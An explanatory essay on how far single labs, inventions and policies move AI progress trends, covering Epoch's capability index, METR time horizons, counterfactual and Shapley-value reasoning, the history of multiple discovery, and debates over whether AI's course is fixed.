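# How much single labs, policies and decisions have moved AI progress trends

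## AI progress trends and what it would mean to move one

AI progress trends are measurements of artificial intelligence tracked over time. Some track what goes into an AI system, chiefly the amount of computation its developer uses. Others track what the finished system can do. Many are close to a straight line when plotted against time on an ordinary or logarithmic scale, and forecasters, companies and governments extend those lines to judge what is coming. The trends depend on the companies that train models, the researchers who publish methods, and the governments that fund some work and restrict other work. A chart alone cannot show how far any single paper, company, law or release has moved a trend, because that is a question of cause and effect.

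### What the lines measure

Most of these systems are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a developer sets by training on text and practice problems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. Labs now rarely publish the number, but outsiders estimate that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 and Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, calculated in 2024 that training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year.

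Better designs, data and training recipes let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency, so with training compute growing 4.5 times a year, effective compute grows nearly thirteenfold. A single invention can be measured in the same terms by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

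These are inputs. For outputs, researchers rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Any one benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores under the formula

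expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score one half. Because models of different generations have overlapping sets of results, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. The numbers themselves are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

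In the data of 1 September 2026 the highest score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that June: 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier, meaning the best performance of any model at a given date, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds, against 6 a year on the line for the older kind of model that did not reason at length before answering. Extended to early December 2026, the faster line stands near 169. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

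Two features of the ECI matter when using it to measure an event. Epoch AI refits the whole model whenever new results come in, so old scores change. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier edition and 153.1 in the September data, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. The spacing of the scale also depends partly on an assumption. Epoch treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which depends on every benchmark following the same logistic shape. Another S-shaped curve might fit about as well and stretch some intervals while shrinking others, though it would hardly change the order of the models.

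METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more tangible unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. It runs each AI system six times on every task, fits a logistic curve relating success to human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and is inconsistent on the rest.

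Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about twelve hours. By May, METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite contained too few tasks that hard. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and estimated that the horizon doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much worse on the open-ended work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The exponential trend therefore describes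 work whose results a computer can check, and an event might move that trend without much changing how well models do work that calls for judgment.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical by as much as individual people differ. That error is less of a problem for questions about how events affected the trend, because it multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor and so cancels when models are compared.

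### Why a constant factor makes a straight line

Suppose a quantity grows by the same factor g every year from a starting value x₀. After t years it is

x(t) = x₀ · g^t, and so log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log g.

The right-hand equation is a straight line in t with slope log g. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from one hour to ten is as long as the step from ten to a hundred, and a quantity that grows by the same factor each year rises by the same distance each year. A doubling time of d days corresponds to g = 2^(365/d), so METR's doubling time of 131 days means nearly sevenfold growth a year, and its 196 days means about 3.6-fold.

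The same algebra converts a sudden improvement into time. If an event multiplies the quantity by k, the line jumps by log k, which would otherwise have taken log k / log g years. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, an invention that cuts the compute needed to a third moves the line ahead by log 3 / log 13, or 0.43 years, which is about five months. An event that doubles the time horizon moves that line ahead by its doubling time, 131 days.

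The ECI can be plotted on a linear axis because equal steps in capability multiply the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. When Epoch launched the index, five points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year equals about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is very close to METR's own figure.

### Four things an event can do

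Suppose Y(t) is the actual frontier at date t, and Y₀(t) is where the frontier would have been if history had been the same up to the event but the event had not happened. The counterfactual effect of the event at date t is Y(t) − Y₀(t). The effect can also be measured in time. If the frontier reached level L at date T(L), and would have reached it at T₀(L) without the event, the time shift for that level is T₀(L) − T(L).

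A level shift is a one-off jump that leaves the later rate of growth unchanged. If the trend is a straight line, dividing a lasting level shift by the slope gives the equivalent lasting time shift. A 5-point jump equals four months of progress on a line that rises 15 ECI points a year, but ten months on one that rises 6 points a year. An estimate in points therefore means little without the slope.

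A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth. The gap it opens is small at first but widens every year, so even a modest slope change eventually outweighs any level shift. Some events may change only who gets there first. If a second lab would have released an equally good model in the same week, then Y and Y₀ are the same, and the event had no effect on the frontier, though it may have changed who profited.

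A jump in the frontier lasts only if later progress builds on it. Suppose the frontier stands at 150 and rises 15 points a year, and a lab then releases a model at 155. If everyone builds on that model and progress continues at the old rate, each later level arrives four months early. But rivals may be unable to improve on the model, and the lab may have already used the improvement it would have released next. The frontier then stays at 155 for four months, until the old trend reaches that level, and afterward it is where it would have been anyway. The table compares both cases with an event that causes no jump but raises the slope from 15 to 20 points a year.

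| Months after the event | Without the event | Lasting 5-point jump | Jump that fades | Slope rises to 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 155.0 | 150.0 |
| 2 | 152.5 | 157.5 | 155.0 | 153.3 |
| 4 | 155.0 | 160.0 | 155.0 | 156.7 |
| 12 | 165.0 | 170.0 | 165.0 | 170.0 |
| 24 | 180.0 | 185.0 | 180.0 | 190.0 |

With the jump that fades, level 155 arrived four months early, level 152 about seven weeks early, and level 156 exactly on time. Some people could use those abilities sooner, which may matter a good deal, but a chart drawn two years later would not show this. At month 12, the lasting jump and the steeper slope both give a reading of 170, so an analyst with only that reading could not tell them apart, although they differ by five points a year later.

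GPT-4 looks like a real example of fading. When it was released in March 2023, it scored 126.2 on the index, about 3 points above the line Epoch draws through the record-setting models of its era. That lead equals about six months of progress at the line's slope. The line reached GPT-4's score in September 2023, when no other model had yet beaten it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it in February 2024 with 126.5, but by then the line was near 129. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls GPT-4's time at the top of the index a record run. However, Epoch fitted the line to GPT-4 and its successors, so it doesn't show how progress would have gone without GPT-4, and the 90% interval on GPT-4's score is more than nine points wide.

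The frontier rises in steps, since each record stands until a model beats it, and analysts have to choose how to fit a trend line to those steps. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four methods: using only models that set a record on release, using only the main numbered releases of three large labs, carrying the best score forward day by day, or joining successive records with sloping segments. When labs issue many small upgrades instead of a few large ones, a chart with one point per release can make progress look faster even though the underlying pace is the same. The last method guards against this. Epoch's broad conclusions held under all four methods, but a claim about one release depends more on the choice of method, because the methods treat individual steps differently.

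The use of AI in AI research is the current candidate for a possible change in slope. METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

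The time shift is the safest of these quantities to measure. Stretching or squeezing the vertical scale changes the size of a jump and can make a straight line bend, but it doesn't change the date on which one model first surpassed another. Someone who distrusts the spacing of the ECI can therefore still accept a claim about how many months sooner a given level was reached, if the claim is based on actual crossing dates. Using the slope to convert points into months, as in the four-month example, is less safe because it assumes that the points are evenly spaced.

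### Whose frontier, and on which date

One event can move the world, country and lab frontiers by different amounts, because each frontier is set by the best model within that group. Removing Claude Fable 5 from Epoch's table of scores on its release date, 9 June 2026, and changing nothing else would make OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro the world's best model, at 161.7. The world frontier would fall by 0.8 points, or three weeks of progress at the current slope. Anthropic's best model would be Claude Opus 4.8 at 157.7, a loss of 4.8 points, or four months. China's best at the time, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.6, would not change.

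The slope for one lab or country can also differ from the slope for the world. Anthropic's best score rose from 146.9 in late September 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. Over almost the same months, the world's best score rose from 150.3 to 162.5, or about 18 points a year. Part of Anthropic's gain was catching up to a level other labs had already reached, and whatever caused that part did not raise the world's best score. Similarly, a restriction on chip sales could hold back the best Chinese model by many months without affecting the world frontier, as long as the leading models come from elsewhere.

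Both the ECI and the time-horizon chart date a model by its release, but the model exists before then. METR (2026) published its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The observations in it date from 23 September, so the model, or at least an early version of it, was already working 47 days before the summary appeared. A lab or government that holds back a finished model delays its release but may not change when it first existed. The release date matters for customers, who gain nothing from a model they cannot use, and for rivals, who learn less from one they cannot test. But the lab that built the model can use it immediately to develop the next one, so the earlier date, which outsiders seldom know, matters for the pace of research inside that lab.

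### Only one history

Y₀, the trend without the event, is never observed. GPT-4 was released in 2023, for example, so nobody can observe that year without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical trials get around it by giving a drug to some patients and not to others, but nobody can run the same experiment with an invention on whole worlds. Researchers therefore have to estimate Y₀ another way, and every method requires an assumption.

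The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without an event is to model the trend. The analyst fits a line to the years before the event, extends it, and treats any departure from it as the event's effect. Normal variation can hide even a sizable effect. For a new record-setting model on 3 December 2026, Epoch's line predicts a score of 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. An event that raised the frontier by five points, about four months of progress, would leave it inside that interval. Larger breaks are visible, but the analyst must still work out what caused them, and in 2024 several changes in how labs train and run models arrived within a few months of one another. More elaborate models try to describe how compute and research produce capability, and then remove one ingredient. Their answers depend on equations that must be estimated from the same single history.

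Comparison groups are better where they exist. If an event affects some labs, countries or research fields but not others, the unaffected ones indicate what the rest would have done without it. This works best when the groups have little influence on each other. AI labs read the same papers, buy chips from the same few suppliers and hire one another's staff, so an event that affects one of them usually affects the others too. A comparison between labs can show that one gained on another, but not how far they moved together, which is what matters for the world frontier.

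Finally, the effect depends on how the contenders, the people working on the same thing at the time, would have responded. The deletion of Claude Fable 5 was crude in this respect, because it simply promoted the runner-up and assumed that nobody would have behaved differently. A rival that sees no new record may hurry less, or may release early a model it had meant to improve for another month. Without the leader's example, it may also take longer to find out that an approach works. The three weeks in that calculation could therefore be too few or too many, depending on how close the others were and how much of their knowledge came from the leader.

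## Would someone else have done it?

Replaceability is the extent to which others would have done the same thing if one actor had not. Someone else might have made the same discovery a week later, or thirty years later. Losing its leader might likewise have set the frontier back by three weeks or by a year, depending on who was close behind.

### Three labs and two founders

Suppose three labs are working toward the same capability without copying one another. Lab A would reach it at month 0, lab B at month 3 and lab C at month 9. The frontier moves when the first lab reaches the capability.

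| Labs removed | Month the capability arrives | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 |

Removing lab B alone changes nothing, but without B, losing lab A would delay the capability by nine months instead of three. The labs' separate effects therefore add up to three months, although together they brought the capability forward by nine.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing such a joint result. Imagine the labs joining one at a time, with C already at work. Record how many months each newcomer saves at the moment it joins, then average over all possible orders. If A joins first, it saves nine months and B then adds nothing. If B joins first, it saves six months and A then saves another three. The shares are therefore

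A: (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 months, and B: (0 + 6) / 2 = 3 months,

which add up to the nine months that the two labs saved.

The opposite problem arises when people need each other. Say two founders start a company that brings a capability forward by 12 months, and neither would have started it alone. Without either founder, the capability would have arrived 12 months later, so their separate counterfactual effects add up to 24 months, twice what they achieved together. The Shapley value gives each of them six. In AI development, rival labs can often replace one another, but a lab, its chip supplier and its main investor may all be necessary. Adding up the months that various papers, companies and policies contributed can therefore easily give a total much larger or smaller than the real one.

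The right measure depends on the question. A government deciding whether to shut down lab A needs the three-month figure, and a government negotiating a treaty that would stop both A and B needs the nine-month figure. The Shapley value is for dividing credit or blame afterward. It is a poor basis for predictions, because no combination of removals in this example delays the capability by the six months it assigns to A. It also depends on whom the analyst counts as a participant. If C counts too, and a fourth lab would have arrived at month 24, the shares become 11 months for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, so A's credit nearly doubles even though A did nothing differently.

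All of this assumes that we know the dates for B and C, but in practice nobody does. Once A publishes, B reads the paper or at least learns that the result is possible, so nobody can observe when B would have succeeded alone. The main exceptions are cases where a second team finished before hearing of the first.

### How often discoveries have a second discoverer

Historians and sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people or groups reach the same result independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention does not depend on any single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

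The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that the ones made only once are the exceptions that need explaining, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Part of the reasoning is that scientists race, and when one publishes an answer, the others drop the problem. What would have been a multiple is then recorded as a single discovery. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

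Whether someone else would have made a discovery is hard to test, but the case of Henry Cavendish, an 18th-century scientist who left many results unpublished, comes close. Others later made many of the same discoveries without having seen his work, though this could take decades. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current in 1781. Georg Ohm published what is now Ohm's law 46 years later, in 1827, after the invention of the battery had made the experiment much easier.

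Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, applied the idea to patents. His paper *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) argues that almost every significant technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time. At least eight people developed steamboats, for instance, and Robert Fulton became famous largely through a broad patent. Lemley thinks this happens because inventors respond to the same demand, and because a sudden fall in the price of a component makes the same products feasible for all of them. He adds that most inventions are small steps from a shared starting point, and that the laws of physics allow only some designs to work. In a rebuttal on the patent-law site IPWatchdog (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson objected that Lemley had relied on historical articles without establishing that the cases in them were inventions, or that they were simultaneous.

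Their complaint applies to counts of multiples in general, because the total depends on how similar two efforts must be to count as the same invention. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, tried to make his criteria explicit. He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and sorted the rival efforts into workable descriptions, serious attempts, and successes or near-successes. Of these inventions, 105 had a rival effort, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The rate hardly varied between decades or between fields such as chemistry and electronics. It was harder to judge whether the efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

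Potter's rates of 55% and 38% apply to famous inventions. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy found far lower rates for ordinary research. A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person shows that they happen, but not how often, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics comes closer to measuring the rate. Of those surveyed, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. Clancy assumes that they were on average halfway through their projects, so he estimates the risk for a whole project at about 2.5%.

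Structural biology offers better data because researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database, usually in confidence, before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to identify separate teams that had unknowingly worked on the same or closely related proteins, which happened for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes at the US patent office over who had invented something first were much rarer, at about 0.02% of successful applications.

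Clancy turns such rates into waiting times. If the chance that somebody else makes a discovery is p each year, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

(1 − p)^t.

If p is 2 to 3% a year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody repeats the work within twenty years. If p is 10%, the chance is 12%. Important problems probably have a higher p. In Hill and Stein's data, the proteins that looked most likely to attract citations also attracted many more teams, and the busiest group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the central discoveries in a body of knowledge are fairly safe from the loss of any one researcher, but the minor ones that branch off them are not. The discoveries most at risk are those whose importance nobody recognizes beforehand, because few people are looking for them.

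By the same formula, a lead is worth only months when the race is very crowded. An even chance that a rival arrives within three months requires about a 94% chance that one arrives within a year, far above any rate in the studies Clancy collected. The chance might be that high when several rich labs pursue a goal they all recognize, but not when a small group pursues an idea that most of the field considers unpromising.

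### Backpropagation

Backpropagation, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, is the best-known example in AI of a discovery that several people made independently. It uses the chain rule of calculus to work backward from the network's output through its layers and calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

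Seppo Linnainmaa described the way of computing derivatives that underlies backpropagation in a master's thesis in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it again in a doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the account in *Nature* that made the method popular.

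So many people discovered the algorithm that it clearly didn't depend on any one of them. But its early discovery did little for AI, since most people working on neural networks took no notice for more than a decade. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, had already described how a field can easily overlook a finding that one person publishes once, and how repeated discovery makes others more likely to notice and use it. Without Linnainmaa or Werbos, AI in 1990 would probably have been much the same. The 1986 paper might have made more difference, even though it wasn't the first, because it also persuaded people that the method was worth using. It is hard to say how much more. The largest gains from backpropagation had to wait for faster chips and bigger datasets, so a delay of a few years in the 1980s might not have affected the performance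 trends of the 2010s.

### The argument that AI's course is already fixed

Three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue from this history that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They think AI that replaces workers entirely will therefore come, and that people can only decide whether to hasten it or leave it to others. In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply, Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God has settled in advance who will be saved.

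They start from the premise that every technology depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. Drago accepts this but notes that many technologies are within reach at any given time, and people can choose which to pursue first. If B depends on A, A has to come first, but most pairs of technologies have no such dependency.

Barnett and colleagues then claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886 on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, whose jet engines reportedly first ran within about a month of each other in 1937. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around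 2020.

Clancy's point about lists applies to the historical cases, since a list of famous simultaneous discoveries leaves out those that nobody duplicated. Also, two people who reach a result independently at about the same time may be the only two who could have done so then. If that was true of Newton and Leibniz, losing Newton alone would have delayed calculus only a little, but losing both might have delayed it by decades, just as removing both A and B from the three-lab example delays the result by nine months. Merton observed that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. He warned that if a funder cut that number to save money, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might not happen for a long time.

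The rivals may also have had a source in common. Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, and without Malthus both might have been later. This problem is serious in AI, where labs share many sources. When several companies released reasoning models within a few months of each other, the timing was good evidence that each company was replaceable, but weak evidence that a paper, dataset or former colleague they all relied on was replaceable too.

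Another premise is that most problems have only one efficient solution, so separate societies develop the same technologies. For example, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency and a standing professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draft animals, but Drago doubts this explanation because people can push carts themselves. Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years.

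The divisions of the 20th century provide more systematic evidence, some of which Clancy reviews. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% as a share of the total, and the topics the two sides studied diverged further each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that had few counterparts in the United States. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on that kind of question. Even so, the end of the separation had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of mathematics. This fits Clancy's picture of a sturdy trunk with fragile twigs. It also partly supports the determinists, because separated communities seem to converge on the big things, though the details and dates differ.

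Barnett and colleagues finally argue that deliberate control won't stop a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They say countries restricted nuclear power because coal and gas could do nearly the same job, but built nuclear weapons despite efforts to limit them because those weapons had no close substitute. They think full automation offers such advantages, since a machine that does a whole job can be copied a thousand times, while a tool that assists a worker still takes the worker's time. They accept human cloning as a counterexample, but answer that any competitive benefit would take many decades to appear and that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation.

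Drago objects that a claim about technology in general has narrowed to one about technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that people went on to build the technology, no example could count against the theory. Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidized for years before it could compete on price. This shows that a society can choose to develop a technology sooner than the market would have. But Barnett and colleagues claim that a society cannot permanently give up something as useful as full automation, and the example does not refute that.

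Drago also cites the AI industry itself as evidence that people's choices shape technology. Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer. That may be right, but Drago lists what people did without estimating when somebody else would have done it, which is the opposite of the determinists' mistake.

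The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible, and a delay that looks trivial in the history of civilization can be enormous on a chart of AI progress. In their own example, GPT-4 was trained two years after it became feasible, and two years is worth 12 ECI points on the older of Epoch AI's trend lines and 28 on the recent one. Even if a technology is certain to arrive within a generation, a single lab or law could shift its arrival by five or ten years. For the same reason, Drago is too quick to see a contradiction when a company calls automation inevitable while recruiting people to bring it about. Lab A in the three-lab example could truthfully say that the capability was coming anyway, even though its staff made it arrive three months sooner.

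### Shannon and the search for irreplaceable work

In *Leading The Parade* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares many famous scientists to the person at the head of a marching band, who walks in front but does not choose the route. Two kinds of historical evidence help to identify these scientists. Someone else may have made the same discovery earlier or at the same time, or the discovery may have come soon after the necessary ideas, data or instruments became available, which suggests that others would soon have made it too. Wentworth adds that replaceability is a matter of degree, and that the real question is how many years the discovery would have been delayed without that scientist.

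Wentworth's main example of someone who was probably not replaceable is Claude Shannon, the engineer and mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon showed how to measure information in bits, regardless of a message's content, and proved that every communication channel has a capacity, the maximum rate up to which suitable coding can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid the foundations about twenty years earlier, but Wentworth knows of nobody who made real progress toward the core results in between. Wentworth also sees no new instrument, data or demand in the 1940s that would explain the timing, and concludes that without Shannon the core ideas would probably have taken decades longer.

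That estimate may be too high. Alan Turing was using a logarithmic unit of evidence during the war, and Norbert Wiener was developing a statistical theory of communication in the same years. Neither had Shannon's coding theorem, but both were working on related ideas, so his measure of information looks more replaceable than the theorem. The test also has a weakness, since a gap of twenty years shows how long the first discovery took, not how much longer the second would have taken. If more and more people were working on communication by the late 1940s, the next person might have needed only five years. The estimate of "decades" is therefore a judgment rather than a measurement, though Shannon still looks much less replaceable than Newton or Leibniz.

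Wentworth proposed running these tests on a long list of discoveries and ranking them by the likely delay. *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a related post, observes that nobody seems to have compiled a list of such discoveries, though lists of multiples exist. When Wentworth gave GPT-4 the job, it rated almost every discovery as replaceable, usually with the same generic argument that the ideas were already circulating.

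Merton's view of genius complicates any such ranking. He argued in the 1963 paper that others would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken many people to make them all. The same could be true of a lab. Suppose one takes five steps in a row, and some rival would have taken each step three months later. If rivals can start on each step only after the one before it, the lab's absence delays the fifth step by 15 months. If they are already working on all five at once, the delay may be only three months. Studying each step separately would make the lab look replaceable in both cases.

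### Knowing how it turned out

Everyone who makes this kind of judgment already knows what happened. In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, the historian Nils Gilman notes that this knowledge makes historical explanation possible, but also often makes outcomes feel overdetermined, as though several causes had each been enough. A historian who works backward from the result will find the steps that led to it, but will more easily miss projects that were equally promising at the time and failed.

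Imagining an alternative history does not fully solve the problem. *Forever Trusting Who We Are. Can We Escape the Present Science?* (2020), a post on a University of Turku blog, discusses the philosopher Luca Tambolo's view that an imagined history of science is plausible only if its results fit reasonably well with those of actual science. That standard means judging alternatives by present knowledge. A writer who imagines biology without Darwin will tend to find a story convincing if it still leads to natural selection, and far-fetched if it leads somewhere else. The post calls this the problem of leaking counterfactuals. The known result shapes the imagined history, which then seems to prove that the result was inevitable.

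Anyone who asks what rival labs would have done without GPT-3 is in the same position. The managers who would have had to approve the money for a much larger language model did not know that it would work much better. We now know this, so it seems obvious that another lab would soon have built one.

The best evidence of what a rival would have done independently dates from before the leader announced its result. Hill and Stein could identify independent work on proteins because the teams had deposited their models before they could read each other's papers. The equivalents in AI are a rival's chip orders, internal proposals, draft papers and training runs from before the announcement. If lab B started a training run before lab A's announcement, that is good evidence that B would have reached the same result around month 3. A similar model that B releases a year later is much weaker evidence,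 because by then B's researchers have read A's paper.

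## Do smooth trendlines show that single events do not matter?

Records of what rivals were doing before an announcement are scarce, so people who doubt that single events matter often point to the trendlines instead. AI capabilities kept rising fairly evenly through the release of ChatGPT, the first American limits on chip sales to China, and the week in 2023 when OpenAI lost and regained its chief executive. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

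1. A measure of progress has stayed close to a straight line for years.
2. Many apparently important events happened during those years.
3. An event that changed progress much would have left a visible jump or bend in the line.

Therefore none of those events changed progress much.

The first premise is roughly true of several measures, but "close" is imprecise, since normal scatter on the ECI can hide several months of progress. The line also steepened in 2024. The second premise is true as well, but the argument only applies to events after the line begins, because the effects of earlier events are already part of its slope.

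The third premise is the weakest. A bend in a trendline is the change between the years before an event and the years after it. This change equals the event's counterfactual effect only if the line would have continued straight without the event. For example, a house with a thermostat stays at 20 degrees through a freezing night because the furnace burns more fuel. The chart of indoor temperature is flat, even though the pipes would have burst without the furnace.

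A long straight trendline is still good evidence against one-off jumps much larger than the line's usual scatter. If progress depended on a few big strokes of luck, they would come at irregular intervals and make the line jagged. A straight line suggests a steadier cause, such as growing budgets for chips, but it is much weaker evidence about who or what keeps the line rising.

### How a line can stay smooth anyway

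Suppose 25 groups contribute to the frontier, all of them build on one another's results, and each adds 0.6 points a year on average. Any one group's progress is erratic, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as large as the average gain itself. If their luck is independent, the yearly total for n groups has

mean 0.6n and standard deviation 0.6√n.

| Groups at work | Average gain a year | Standard deviation | Scatter relative to gain | Years to gain 150 points |
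|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 20% | 10.0 |
| 24 | 14.4 | 2.9 | 20% | 10.4 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 22% | 12.5 |

Without one group, the line is 4% flatter but just as smooth, and a level that would have taken ten years arrives five months late. Nobody who saw only the flatter line would guess that anything was missing. Even if one lab supplied a third of all progress, a little every month, its absence would make the line a third flatter but no rougher. The smooth line does rule out a lab that supplied a third of the decade's progress in a single month.

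Rivals also adjust their efforts. A lab that falls behind may spend more, copy the leader or bring a release forward, and a lab that is comfortably ahead may take its time. These responses pull the frontier back toward its old course after a shock. If rivals could have made up for a missing lab at little cost, that lab didn't matter much to the frontier. But if they could have kept up only by doubling their spending, the steady trendline doesn't show that large cost, and they may be unable to repeat it.

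People sometimes work to keep a trend going. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He changed the period to two years in 1975. Moore's law became a target as well as a forecast, because chipmakers, their suppliers and their customers all planned around it. From the early 1990s until 2016 the industry published roadmaps of what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve and by when. When a new method of printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light came more than a decade late, chipmakers roughly kept to the schedule by printing each layer in several passes with older machines. The trendline stayed fairly straight because companies spent what was needed to keep up with it. So the forecast may have been an influential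 event, although chips were already improving at that rate before Moore wrote about it.

A record curve also includes only the leading results. It does not show how close the runner-up was, so it cannot show how much losing the leader would have mattered. It also omits projects that nobody funded, some of which might have made the curve steeper.

A logarithmic axis makes a large change look small. On a chart that is 20 centimeters tall and spans ten powers of ten, a doubling takes up six millimeters. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so a doubling equals five and a half months of growth. That could easily be the entire effect of a law or a paper.

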